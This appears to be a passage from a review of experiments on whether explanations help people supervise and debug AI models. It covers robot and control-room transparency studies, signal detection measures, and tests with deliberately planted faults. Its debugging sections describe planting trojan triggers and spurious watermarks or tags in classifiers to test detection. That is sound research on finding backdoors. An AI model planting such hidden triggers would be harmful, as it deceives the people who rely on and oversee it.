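The most direct evidence comes from experiments that give people different displays and measure how well they work.

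### Building a house with a robot

Participants in the first study by Paleja and colleagues only watched Minecraft. In the second study, 30 people aged 18 to 23, all with at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience, built the house with the robot. They first built it alone, which taught them the design and gave the researchers a measure of their speed. Each person then built it three times with the robot, once with no explanation, once with the short status text and once with the decision trees, in random order. The researchers told them they were working with three different robots, but the programming was the same each time. The researchers measured performance by the time taken to finish the 89-piece house.

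Half of the players saw explanations that covered both the robot's actions and its guess about what the player was doing. The other half saw only explanations of the robot's actions.

The players' solo build times fell into two clusters, so Paleja and colleagues divided the players into 17 "experts" and 13 "novices" and analysed each group separately.

| Comparison | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
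| Status text or decision trees compared with no explanation | Faster with the status text (p < 0.05); no benefit from the trees | Slower with explanations (p < 0.05) |
| Status text compared with decision trees | Faster with the status text (p < 0.05) | No difference reported |
| Robot's actions only compared with actions and guesses | No significant difference | Faster with actions only (p < 0.05) |

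The kind of explanation accounted for roughly 30% of the variation within novices' build times (F(2, 22) = 4.67). This is a large effect, but an estimate from 13 people is very imprecise. The evidence that explanations slowed the experts down is weaker (t(33) = 2.09, p ≈ 0.04). The researchers divided the players only after seeing their solo times and then ran several tests on each group, so a result just under 0.05 could be due to chance. However, experts who saw less of the robot's reasoning also finished faster, which is consistent with the idea that reading about the robot slowed them down.

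Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts already had a fair idea of what a helpful robot would do, so they learned little from the explanations and were distracted from building. They also suggest that novices benefited from reading a few words but were overloaded by a pair of decision trees. However, scores on the NASA Task Load Index did not differ significantly between the displays, and the overload is inferred from novices' build times.

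A designer who relied on the viewers' awareness scores from the first study would have chosen the trees, but novices would have worked faster with the status text and experts with no explanation. The players' opinions would have misled the designer too. Both novices and experts considered the robot with the trees more intelligent and a better partner than the unexplained one.

Perhaps the trees improved the players' awareness, as they had the viewers', but the benefit didn't make up for the time it took to study them. Or perhaps the players were too busy building to take in the trees, so their awareness didn't improve. Paleja and colleagues can't tell which, because they measured awareness only in the first study. They had a good reason, since stopping a timed task to ask questions could have affected the times. But the viewers' scores may be a poor guide to what a busy player knows.

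### Three experiments in a nuclear control room

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) tested transparent displays with licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator.

The first two experiments studied automation that controls individual plant components, such as controllers that keep a reading at a set value and interlocks that block unsafe actions. The more transparent versions showed the automatic activity next to the component on the operators' usual displays. They also had some dedicated displays for controllers and programs, and messages about what the automation was doing. In the third experiment, an automated agent ran the procedure for starting up the plant from cold. Two extra displays showed the agent's current step, what it had done, what it would do next and any alerts.

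Van de Merwe and colleagues give the results in their review.

| Experiment | Awareness | Workload | Performance with more transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: components, with messages about what had failed | No difference (SART) | Lower | Faster responses to upsets, more deviations detected, more goals achieved |
| 2: components, with messages that could also say why | Higher when the messages gave the reason (SART) | Lower | Improved in the same ways as in experiment 1 |
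| 3: an agent running the whole plant | No difference (Process Overview Measure) | No difference | Fewer deviations detected and fewer checks of plant information; no difference in goals achieved |

In the third experiment, the displays that explained the agent made operators worse at noticing problems in the plant. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators may have lacked the capacity to monitor the agent and the plant at once, and that the separate displays drew their attention.

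Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that designers shouldn't assume that what works for component automation will work for agents. That caution is justified, but the experiments don't show that the agent itself was the problem. The third experiment differed from the earlier ones in both what the automation did and how operators got information about it. Showing the agent's activity on the operators' usual displays might have avoided the loss. To find out, researchers would have to test the same agent with both layouts.

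Here too, awareness scores alone would have missed a benefit in experiment 1, where performance improved, and a potentially dangerous loss in experiment 3, where detection of deviations got worse. Measured awareness stayed the same in both. The instruments may partly explain this. SART mostly reflects how confident people feel, so it could have missed a real improvement. It is harder to explain why the Process Overview Measure missed the loss, since its questions cover recent changes in the plant and its scores should fall when operators stop noticing them.

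### Performance and workload in other experiments

Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments and found the clearest performance benefits where people had to judge an agent's proposals. In three of these experiments, people with more transparent displays were better at accepting good proposals and rejecting bad ones. Another showed no difference, and none showed worse decisions. In an air traffic experiment, aircraft also came too close together less often.

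The effect on speed was less consistent. More transparency made people faster at dealing with proposals in two experiments and slower in one, and made no difference in another. Slower responses aren't necessarily worse, because people may be using the time to check proposals they would otherwise have accepted unchecked. In one experiment, airline pilots who got more information about suggested landing sites checked the plans less, which saves time when a suggestion is right but makes an error easier to miss when it is wrong.

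Performance mostly improved when people supervised an agent and could step in, though the third control-room experiment was the main exception. When people only monitored, there was little performance to measure, so we can't tell from these experiments whether better awareness would have helped.

Workload rose in only two of the experiments that reported it. In one, people took longer looks at the display when it contained more symbols. They may just have been reading the new information, but longer looks could still matter for someone who should be looking elsewhere. In the other, people who supervised a robot in a maze reported more physical demand, which the researchers attributed to having more text to read. In the remaining experiments, workload stayed the same or fell. Extra information can save effort if the operator would otherwise have to work it out.

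However, explanations can hurt performance without raising workload ratings. Neither the Minecraft experts nor the operators in the third control-room experiment reported a heavier workload with the explanations, but both groups did worse at part of their job. People can pay too much attention to a display and too little to their other tasks without feeling busier.

Only five of the review's 17 studies measured awareness, workload and performance together. In three, performance improved while awareness improved or stayed the same and workload fell or stayed the same. A fourth found higher workload with no gain in awareness or accuracy, and the fifth found no effect on any of the three measures. The review reports only the direction of each change, so even where awareness and performance both improved, it can't show whether the people who gained awareness were the ones who performed better.

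Research on the SAT model has a similar gap. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) reviewed the attempts to validate the model and found that performance sometimes improved as predicted and sometimes didn't. Three of the publications contained no results on awareness, although the model's name and purpose come from situation awareness. If performance improves in such a study, nobody can tell whether awareness was the reason.

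### When can awareness stand in for performance?

Serious accidents are too rare to count in an experiment with 40 people, and researchers can't stage real ones, so they sometimes have to measure awareness instead. Awareness is a reasonable substitute if the probes cover knowledge that operators need for a specific action. Researchers can check this in a simulator. With the warehouse robots, for example, they can test whether supervisors who know that aisle C is clear are more likely to reopen it than those who don't. If both groups behave the same way, that probe is a poor measure of the quality of supervision, even if an explanation improves the answers.

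The substitution is also reasonable when earlier experiments with similar operators doing the same job have shown that this particular knowledge changes what people do. An average correlation across studies in cockpits, hospitals and driving simulators can't show that it does so in a warehouse.

When people have to read an explanation while they work, researchers need to measure both situation awareness and task performance, because a test of what the explanation taught them won't capture the time and attention it took. This applies to most live displays, especially those for experienced operators, who have less to learn from an explanation but can lose as much time reading it. Researchers also need both measures to claim that an explanation makes work faster or safer.

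Interruptions need not prevent this. The same operators can do some runs with freezes and others without, in random order, and the researchers can measure performance only in the uninterrupted runs. Before the experiment, the researchers should write down which probes ought to predict which actions. That would meet Endsley's objection about irrelevant measures and keep the researchers from choosing which measures are relevant after seeing the results.

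Measuring both awareness and performance also helps explain a disappointing result. If awareness improves but performance doesn't, the operators may lack the time or the controls to act on what they know, in which case a better explanation won't help. If neither improves, the operators may not be reading the explanation, and a shorter one might help. If performance improves but awareness doesn't, the probes may have missed the knowledge that mattered, or the operators may simply be following instructions on the display. An operator who brakes only because the display shows "brake" will do badly when the display is wrong, so the next test should include runs with incorrect instructions.

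## How do studies measure whether people can debug an AI system?

The main difficulty in testing whether people can debug an AI system is establishing what counts as a fault.

When an ordinary program gives a wrong answer, a programmer can usually trace it to a line of code that doesn't do what the specification requires. A trained model rarely has such a line. As Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni point out, the bug usually involves the training data and the learning process, so correct code can produce a faulty model. Often there is no specification either. Developers train a model to recognise dogs because nobody can write down which pixels make a photograph a picture of a dog. A model can also give right answers for a bad reason. If it detects arthritis from a hospital's tag on the X-ray, it will do well until it is used on X-rays from another hospital.

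### Classes of fault

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) sorts faults by where they enter the process of training and using a model. Training looks for the parameters *θ* that minimise *L*(*X*, *Y*; *θ*), which measures the model's errors on training inputs *X* with labels *Y*. The trained model then computes an output *f*(*x*; *θ*) for each new input *x*. Any of these components can be defective.

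| Class of fault | Where the defect is | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Data contamination | Training inputs or labels | Every bird appears against the sky and every dog against bamboo; 10% of the labels are wrong |
| Model contamination | Learned parameters | A software error resets some of the parameters to random values |
| Test-time contamination | New inputs | A model trained on some dog breeds receives photographs of others |

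An explanation that exposes one kind of fault may be useless for finding another. For example, a saliency map can highlight a suspicious background, but it may not help people spot a wrong label, because a mislabelled photo of a dog looks like any other photo of a dog.

The classes do not cover every fault. One reviewer, in comments published by the NeurIPS conference, noted that a model can also pick up faults from badly chosen unlabelled data in an earlier round of training. The same reviewer doubted that every fault belongs to a single class. For example, when an attacker fools a model by slightly altering an image, it isn't clear whether the fault lies in the model or the data. Adebayo and colleagues accept that their scheme covers only standard training on labelled examples. The scheme is still convenient for experimenters because they can deliberately create a fault of each class.

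### Detection tasks

The simplest task is to accept or reject a model. In the 2020 study, 54 people played quality-assurance testers at an imaginary company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of four dog breeds at a time, with the model's predictions and saliency maps. They then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, and gave a reason. The researchers compared the ratings of faulty and normal models.

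A low rating for a faulty model doesn't show that the explanation helped. If the model calls a poodle a beagle, anyone who knows dogs can reject it without looking at the explanation map. A reviewer for NeurIPS suggested using only images that the model classifies correctly, so that participants couldn't rely on wrong predictions. This would also test the case where explanations are most needed, when a model is right for the wrong reason. The reviewer also objected that participants could choose only one reason for their rating, although they might have used both the predictions and the maps.

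In other studies, participants choose the better of two models, and researchers compare the share of correct choices with the 50% expected from guessing. General suspicion doesn't help participants choose because it applies equally to both models. But developers rarely have a sound version of a faulty model to compare it with, and participants can choose the better model without knowing what is wrong with the other.

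People can also judge individual outputs. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as detecting inaccurate and unfair outputs. Someone who catches a wrong output may prevent harm in that case but may not have noticed the pattern behind it.

### Diagnosis tasks

Researchers can test diagnosis by asking people to name the feature that a model wrongly relies on. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) describes one such test, in which the experimenters planted 12 "trojans" in an image classifier. A trojan is a hidden association between a trigger, such as a particular sticker, and an output chosen by whoever planted it. For each explanation tool, 100 people looked at images the tool had produced and picked the trigger from eight options.

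Guessing from the list of answers would be right 12.5% of the time. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), a report on a later contest, gives 49% as the score to beat. Correcting for blind guessing, as is done with awareness probes, lowers this to (0.49 − 0.125)/0.875, or about 42%. Even 42% overstates what people would find unaided, because the right answer was on the list. The contest therefore also included four secret trojans whose triggers entrants had to work out for themselves.

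*Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) describes an open-ended debugging test. The researchers planted words in film reviews, for instance by inserting one of six neutral adjectives into positive training reviews. Nine graduate students looked at reviews the model had misclassified and named the words they suspected and the label each word favoured. They could also enter their own text and see how the model classified it.

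The study recorded how many planted words the students identified, whether they matched words to the right labels, how often they queried the model and how long they took. Only the first measures diagnosis well. When the explanations were influential training examples, students matched the labels perfectly but identified only 3.7% of the planted words. They also finished soonest, mainly because most of them gave up.

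In another diagnosis task, people predict the model's output on a new or altered input. They may score well only because they know the subject. If a model is 90% accurate, someone who always predicts the right answer will match 90% of its outputs and miss every one of its errors.

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) reduced this problem by using a task that people do badly. Its models classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake with almost 90% accuracy, while people manage about 60%. Participants guessed the model's output, then had three minutes to edit the review to lower the model's confidence in that output. During training, they saw highlighted words and could watch the highlights and the confidence change as they typed. A test review without highlights followed every two training reviews, to measure what participants had learned.

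The study scored correct guesses, the average fall in the model's confidence and the share of reviews for which the model changed its answer. Arora and colleagues consider guessing the output too coarse a measure on its own, because a participant may have learned that certain words make the model more likely to answer "fake" without being able to work out how all the words in a review combine to determine its answer. The editing task can measure this partial knowledge.

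Participants had to edit the reviews without changing the reviewer's experience of the hotel. They could replace "My husband and I" with "We", for example, but could not invent rude staff, because changing the facts might have changed the answer. Even a large fall in confidence doesn't show that the model is faulty, since some of the words may be good evidence of a fake. Participants could also still see the model's confidence during the test, so they could lower it by trial and error. Measuring how much the explanation contributed requires a comparison with people who never saw one.

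### Repair tasks

In the repair studies that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni survey, people inspect explanations of a model's behavior and give feedback. They might correct labels, mark words that the model should ignore, or switch off features it has learned. The researchers then update the model by adjusting its parameters directly, cleaning the data and retraining, or changing the training process. Most studies compare the model's accuracy, or a related measure, before and after the update.

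The choice of test data can reverse the result. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained one classifier on pictures in which 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a watermark, and another on pictures without watermarks. The table gives the probability that each classifier ranks a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture.

| Training pictures | Test: watermark mostly on dogs | Test: watermark equally common on both |
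|---|---|---|
| Watermark mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 |

Suppose a repair made the first classifier behave like the second. Its score would fall from 0.92 to 0.85 on test data with the same flaw as the training data, so the repair would look like a failure. But its score would rise from 0.79 to 0.87 on balanced data. Studies therefore need to test repairs on fresh data in which the spurious correlation no longer holds.

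Better accuracy on suitable data doesn't prove that anyone understood the fault, because correcting labels improves a model even if the person has no idea what it learned from the wrong ones. For a fair comparison, researchers need to give another group the same time to label examples without explanations, as Kulesza and colleagues did in a 2015 study covered by the survey. They also need to test the whole model after each round, because a series of changes that each fix one prediction can make overall performance worse.

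### Planting a fault

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted three signals: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. An experiment of this kind has six steps:

1. Choose a signal that is irrelevant to the task. This takes knowledge of the subject, since only a medical expert can say for certain that a mark on an X-ray means nothing.
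2. Add the signal to the training images of one class. In a dataset for estimating bone age, for example, put the hospital tag on every hand X-ray of a child who has not reached puberty.
3. Train a model on the altered images and a clean control model without the planted correlation.
4. Check that the first model relies on the signal and that the control doesn't.
5. Show people explanations of the models and ask for a judgement. Give a comparison group the predictions alone.
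6. Score the judgements of both the faulty and the clean model.

Adebayo and colleagues define a "spurious score" for the check in step 4. They take untagged images that the model doesn't assign to the pre-puberty class, add the tag, and calculate the fraction that the model now assigns to that class. If 180 out of 200 X-rays switch, the score is 0.90. They call a model spurious if it scores above 0.85 and normal if it scores below 0.1 for every signal and class.

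Without such a check, the answer key may be wrong. In *AttributionLab* (2023), one network reached 100% accuracy using only some of the features the researchers had designed for it. An explanation that left out the unused features would have been correct, but it would have counted as wrong under an answer key based on the design.

The bird and dog pictures in the 2020 study had a similar problem. The model classified backgrounds alone with 97% accuracy, and Adebayo and colleagues assumed that the ideal explanation would highlight only the background. But *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) found that a model trained on those pictures could also do well from the animals alone. It had learned to use both, so an explanation that highlighted part of the bird might have been accurate.

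The spurious score doesn't fully solve this. It shows that adding the tag is enough to change the answer, but the model may still use the bones as well. Zhou and colleagues get a stronger guarantee by weakening the genuine evidence. They keep each original label with probability *r* and otherwise flip it, and then add a watermark according to the new label. With two classes, the expected accuracy of a model that ignores the watermark is at most

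max(*r*, 1 − *r*).

With *r* = 0.5, the original image carries no information about the new label, so a model that scores 95% on a large test set must be using the watermark. This makes the test less realistic, because the model has no valid features to learn. In practice, a faulty model usually uses some valid features too, as when it relies on both the bones and the tag.

The answer key must also accept explanations that point to a missing signal. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom. A model can recognise a negative image by the empty space at the top, so an explanation that highlights this space is correct.

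Studies need the clean control model because some explanations highlight anything conspicuous. Clark and colleagues found that five popular attribution methods gave extra importance to a watermark whether it was associated with dogs in the training images, equally common on cats and dogs, or absent. Someone who tested only the faulty model would have wrongly concluded that the methods had found the fault.

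### Three measures of a spurious signal

Before testing people, Adebayo and colleagues compare the explanations using three similarity measures. A high score is good only for the first.

| Measure | What it compares, using the hospital tag as the example | Meaning of a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Known Spurious Signal Detection (K-SSD) | The faulty model's explanation of a tagged image with an ideal one that highlights only the tag | The method reveals the tag |
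| Cause for Concern (CCM) | The faulty and clean models' explanations of the same untagged image | Nothing would alert a user who hasn't thought of the tag |
| False Alarm (FAM) | The clean and faulty models' explanations of the same tagged image | The clean model looks faulty too |

The study compares saliency maps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which measures how similar the visual structure of two images is. It treats 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. On the hand X-rays, Guided Backpropagation scored 0.81 on K-SSD, which means it highlighted the tag when the model relied on it. But its CCM of 0.75 shows that it gave little warning without a tagged image, and its FAM of 0.68 shows that it made the clean model look suspicious.

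A low CCM score means that the clean and faulty models' explanations differ, but a user normally has no clean model for comparison. Two clean models trained from different random starting points may also produce somewhat different maps. Researchers could first measure that ordinary variation and then check whether the faulty model differs by more.

Scores computed from explanations also don't measure what people will understand. According to *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), earlier research had not established whether graded differences in an explanation's computed correctness affect human understanding. Adebayo and colleagues therefore added an experiment in which 200 people rated models from 1 to 5, as in the 2020 study. The researchers told one group about possible spurious signals and left the other to discover them.

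### Hits, false alarms and d′

A person who rejects every model will catch every faulty one. To account for this, researchers can use signal detection theory to measure how well people tell faulty models from clean ones, separately from how readily they reject models in general. Psychologists developed the theory for tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise. In a debugging study, a hit is rejecting a faulty model and a false alarm is rejecting a clean one.

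Suppose people judge 100 faulty and 100 clean models. With explanation A, they reject 80 of the faulty models and 60 of the clean ones. With explanation B, they reject 60 of the faulty models and 20 of the clean ones. A has the higher hit rate, but it also makes people reject most of the clean models.

The usual measure of skill is

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where *z*(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a proportion *p* of the curve below it. For the two explanations,

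*d′* for A = *z*(0.80) − *z*(0.60) ≈ 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59

*d′* for B = *z*(0.60) − *z*(0.20) ≈ 0.25 + 0.84 = 1.09.

A *d′* of 0 means people can't tell faulty models from clean ones. B is therefore a much better explanation, even though its hit rate is lower.

*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) also describes a measure of bias, *c*, which is minus half the sum of the two *z* values. It is about −0.55 for A and 0.29 for B, which means that people using A leaned towards rejecting models and people using B leaned towards accepting them.

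Even if a missed fault could kill somebody, a company would do better to choose B over A and tell its testers to be more suspicious. If *d′* stayed at 1.09 while their hit rate rose to A's 80%, their false-alarm rate would rise to about 40%, still well below A's 60%.

The percentage of correct judgements is a less reliable measure than *d′*. In an example from *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026), one person has 84% hits and 16% false alarms, and another has 98% hits and 50% false alarms. The first is right 84% of the time and the second 74%, but both have a *d′* of about 2, which means they are equally good at telling the two kinds of item apart. The second scores lower because they are readier to answer "yes".

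These measures work only if participants also judge models without bugs. Wixted calls testing people on only one kind of item a surprisingly common mistake. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) warns that a test that scores only hits "rewards suspicion". For tests of how well people check AI-assisted work, it recommends including true but surprising statements alongside the errors. A debugging study could similarly include bug-free models whose explanations look odd.

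Small studies often produce hit rates of 100% or false-alarm rates of zero, which make *d′* infinite. Researchers commonly correct for this by adding 0.5 to the numbers of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the numbers of faulty and clean models. Someone who rejects all five faulty models and none of the five clean ones then has a hit rate of 5.5/6, a false-alarm rate of 0.5/6, and a *d′* of about 2.8.

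The formula also assumes that people's impressions of faulty and clean models follow bell curves of equal width. Researchers can test this assumption with ratings, but not with yes-or-no answers. On a scale from 1 to 5, they can count only ratings of 1 as rejections, then ratings of 1 or 2, and so on up to 4, which gives four pairs of hit and false-alarm rates. The area under the curve plotted from these pairs measures skill regardless of how readily each person rejects models. It runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination. Both studies by Adebayo and colleagues collected ratings suited to this analysis, though they mainly report medians and comparisons of average ratings.

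Helpfulness ratings can mislead here too. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that the explanations people considered more helpful were associated with worse detection of wrong answers.

### How realistic are the tests?

Planted faults tend to be much more clear-cut than natural ones. The organisers of the SaTML contest describe trojans as only a basic sanity check, because many real bugs are unlike them. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni report the related criticism that many debugging studies use faults so obvious that simple text cleaning, such as deleting punctuation, would remove them.

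A natural fault reported in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* illustrates the difference. The researchers suspected that a classifier of toxic tweets relied on the symbol "@", so they masked it. About 10.5% of the predictions changed, compared with 1.8% when they masked a random token. In the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues, a model counted as spurious only if adding the signal changed more than 85% of its answers. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because one test removes a signal and the other adds it, but a user would clearly have far fewer chances to notice the effect of "@".

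A map can't highlight every natural fault, either. The same researchers suspected that a question-answering model relied on the form of questions such as "Is X the same as Y?" When they changed these to "Is X different from Y?", every answer should have reversed, but only 23% did. Rewording the questions exposed the fault, but people asked to name a suspicious word would have missed it because it didn't lie in any single word.

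Telling people what to look for also makes debugging easier. Someone who knows that a hospital tag may be the problem can find a tagged image and check whether the map highlights the tag. This is a fair test of whether an explanation can confirm a suspicion, which is a large part of real debugging, but it gives little evidence of whether the person would have thought of the tag. Even without a hint, showing participants only tagged images draws attention to the tag. A good study therefore includes people who receive no hint and mixes tagged with untagged images.

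Some studies do not involve people. Of the 15 repair studies in Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's survey, four used simulated users, including all three in which the researchers injected wrong labels. In one of these, the experimenters flipped 10% of the labels and supplied the true label as feedback whenever the explanation pointed to a suspicious example. This quickly tests whether the update works with perfect feedback, but real users make mistakes, get interrupted and lose patience. The trojan researchers also tried using CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to answer their multiple-choice questions. A model may detect a trigger that people miss, or the reverse, so its score needs checking against human answers.

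None of the 15 debugging studies considered the total time needed to generate explanations, collect feedback and update the model. Most compared a model before and after the repair, or several versions of the researchers' own method. Differences in interfaces, instructions and participants make it hard to compare results across studies.

Developers also have simpler methods, such as counting which words go with which labels, looking through the errors or trying altered inputs. The film-review study let people try inputs but left out word-counting tools because they can't explain a particular wrong prediction. However, a developer who wants to know whether the training data contain a suspicious word would sensibly start by counting. In the toxic-tweet case, two methods that used only the training data also ranked several of the suspicious tokens highly. To show that an explanation is worth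 adding, a study would have to give one group the explanation and the simpler methods, give another group only the simpler methods, and allow both the same amount of time.

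## Do explanations help people find faults in a model?

Much of the early optimism about explanations as debugging tools came from an experiment with photographs of wolves and huskies. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) tested LIME, a feature-attribution method that estimates how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output by hiding different parts and recording how the output changes. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, regardless of the animal's appearance.

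The 27 participants were graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers, eight of them correct. The classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they would trust it in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions.

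The number of students who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. The rise is very unlikely to be due to chance. Ribeiro and colleagues don't report how many students changed their answers in each direction, but even in the least favourable case, where 15 students started mentioning snow or the background and two stopped, an exact test gives *p* ≈ 0.002. The evidence for the fall in trust is weaker, because *p* could be anywhere from 0.016 to 0.09 depending on how many students changed in each direction.

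### What the wolf experiment lacked

No group saw the photographs twice without explanations. Nearly half the students had already noticed the snow on their first look, and some of the others might have noticed it without explanations if they had looked again or been asked again.

The students judged the bad classifier without a sound one for comparison, so we can't tell whether the explanations helped them recognise a fault or just made them more suspicious. The ten photographs were also unusually helpful, since both of the classifier's mistakes clearly suggested that it relied on snow. A developer with thousands of photographs would first have to find such cases.

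Another experiment in the same paper avoids the problem of general suspicion. Online workers compared two classifiers that sorted texts into Christianity and atheism. One scored 94.0% on its own test data but only 57.3% on fresh web pages, because it relied on things like authors' names. The other scored 88.6% and 69.0%. For each type of explanation, 100 people chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. Most chose correctly, although choosing by the usual test scores would have given the wrong answer. However, the experiment had no comparison group that chose without explanations.

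*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) repeated the wolf test with a proper comparison group. Participants studied a few photographs with the classifier's answers, and some participants also saw explanations. They all then predicted its answers to new photographs. Three attribution methods (Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad) significantly improved their predictions. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which presents the same experiment, describes another control group that saw uninformative explanations. This group's predictions were worse than those of people who saw no explanations, so the benefit didn't come from just having more to look at. Explanations can evidently help people understand a classifier that relies on something as visible as snow, though predicting its answers is not quite the same as naming the fault.

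### Planted backgrounds and wrong labels

The 2020 experiments by Adebayo and colleagues covered a wider range of faults. The researchers first checked what the explanations contained, using a bird-and-dog classifier that had learned from planted backgrounds. Maps from 15 attribution methods had similarity scores of 0.78 to 0.98 against a reference map, but the researchers had adjusted that reference using each method's own response to an empty background, which makes a high score easier to get. Against a plain outline of the background, most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.1.

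Wrong labels were much harder to detect. The researchers flipped 10% of the training labels, then compared the map for each mislabelled picture with the map from a model trained with the correct label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, so a user who saw such a map would have little reason to suspect the label.

The table gives the 54 participants' median recommendations for the dog-breed classifiers, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

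| Classifier | Gradient maps | SmoothGrad maps | Integrated Gradients maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Planted backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong training labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants firmly rejected the classifier with wrong training labels, but they overwhelmingly gave its predictions as the reason. They also relied on predictions when they rejected a classifier with reset parameters and one given photographs of unfamiliar breeds. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that using dog breeds as the subject may have encouraged this reliance.

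The maps seem to have mattered more when the fault was a planted background. Most participants said the maps didn't highlight what they expected, and with two of the three methods the median rating was two points lower than for the normal classifier. Some people still recommended the faulty classifier. They could see that the maps looked odd without being sure that this was a reason to reject the classifier. Because everyone saw maps, the experiment can't show how people would have rated the same classifier from its predictions alone.

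### Faults that nobody has pointed out

In their 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues added a group without explanations and warned only some participants about possible spurious signals. About half of the 200 participants had trained a machine-learning model before.

Besides SmoothGrad maps, the study tested explanations from TCAV and influence functions. TCAV measures how much a classifier's output depends on a user-defined concept, such as a hospital tag. Influence functions rank the training images by how much they affected a particular output. The median ratings, on the same 1-to-5 scale, were as follows.

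| Explanation | No warning: normal model | No warning: faulty model | Warning: normal model | Warning: faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people gave the faulty model a median rating of 3 with each kind of explanation and 4 with no explanation. The explanations made them somewhat more doubtful, but no group clearly rejected the model. With a warning, only the TCAV group clearly rejected it.

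Most of the people who received a warning still failed to reject the faulty model. This result is less encouraging than the study's overall conclusion that explanations can reveal a visible fault if the user knows about it in advance. That conclusion rests mainly on measurements of the explanations themselves.

Even the TCAV result may not show that the warning helped people tell the models apart. The warning lowered the median rating of the faulty model from 3 to 2, but it also lowered that of the normal model from 4 to 3, so the gap stayed at one point. In signal detection terms, the warning may have changed people's bias rather than their skill. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this.

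Some faults did not show up clearly in the explanations, however well people interpreted them. The attribution methods and TCAV struggled to reveal that a model relied on a blurred background, even when the researchers tested for it directly.

### Random maps and perfect maps

If people use explanations to judge a model, a ridiculous explanation should make them trust it less. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) tested this in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* by asking 1,058 people to guess ages from photographs of faces. Most also saw a neural network's guess, and some saw a saliency map with it.

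The sensible maps came from the network itself and mostly highlighted the eyes, the mouth and lines on the face. The "spurious" maps came from another network that had learned to use the brightness of the background, so they often highlighted the wall as well. The random maps highlighted patches near the edge of the picture rather than the face.

People who guessed alone were wrong by an average of 10.0 years. When they saw the network's guess, the average error was 8.4 years. It was 8.0 when they also saw a sensible map, 8.5 with a spurious map and 8.7 with a random map. None of the differences between maps was significant, although the experiment had a 93% chance of detecting a difference of one year. Introducing the network as a teammate called Pat, with a picture and no information about how it worked, also gave an error of 8.0. Participants rated even the random explanations 4.71 out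 of 7 for being understandable and reasonable, compared with 5.37 for the sensible ones.

These results are evidence against the idea that people automatically use maps to decide how far to trust a prediction, but they are weaker evidence about whether maps help people find faults. Every group saw guesses from the same fairly good network, so people who ignored a bad map were no worse off. The task also did not require anyone to name a fault, though some people noticed one anyway and described the maps as "totally out of whack, like on the wall".

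Alternatively, the maps in these studies may not have been good enough. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) therefore created "oracle" maps, artificial explanations that followed simple rules and pointed to the right answer, and tested them on 42 people with machine learning experience.

In the first task, participants chose between two models for detecting buses and trains. One had learned from correctly labeled pictures, and the other from pictures of cars, vans and trucks labeled as buses and trains. The difference between the two models' oracle maps always indicated which model was right. In the second task, participants predicted whether blurring part of a picture would change a model's answer. The oracle maps for this task were strong but imperfect clues.

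| Explanation available during the test | Correct choices between models | Correct predictions about blurring |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| GradCAM | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle | 75.6% | 68.1% |

None of the differences from the group without explanations was significant after correction for multiple tests. Groups that saw explanations only while learning about the models didn't do significantly better either.

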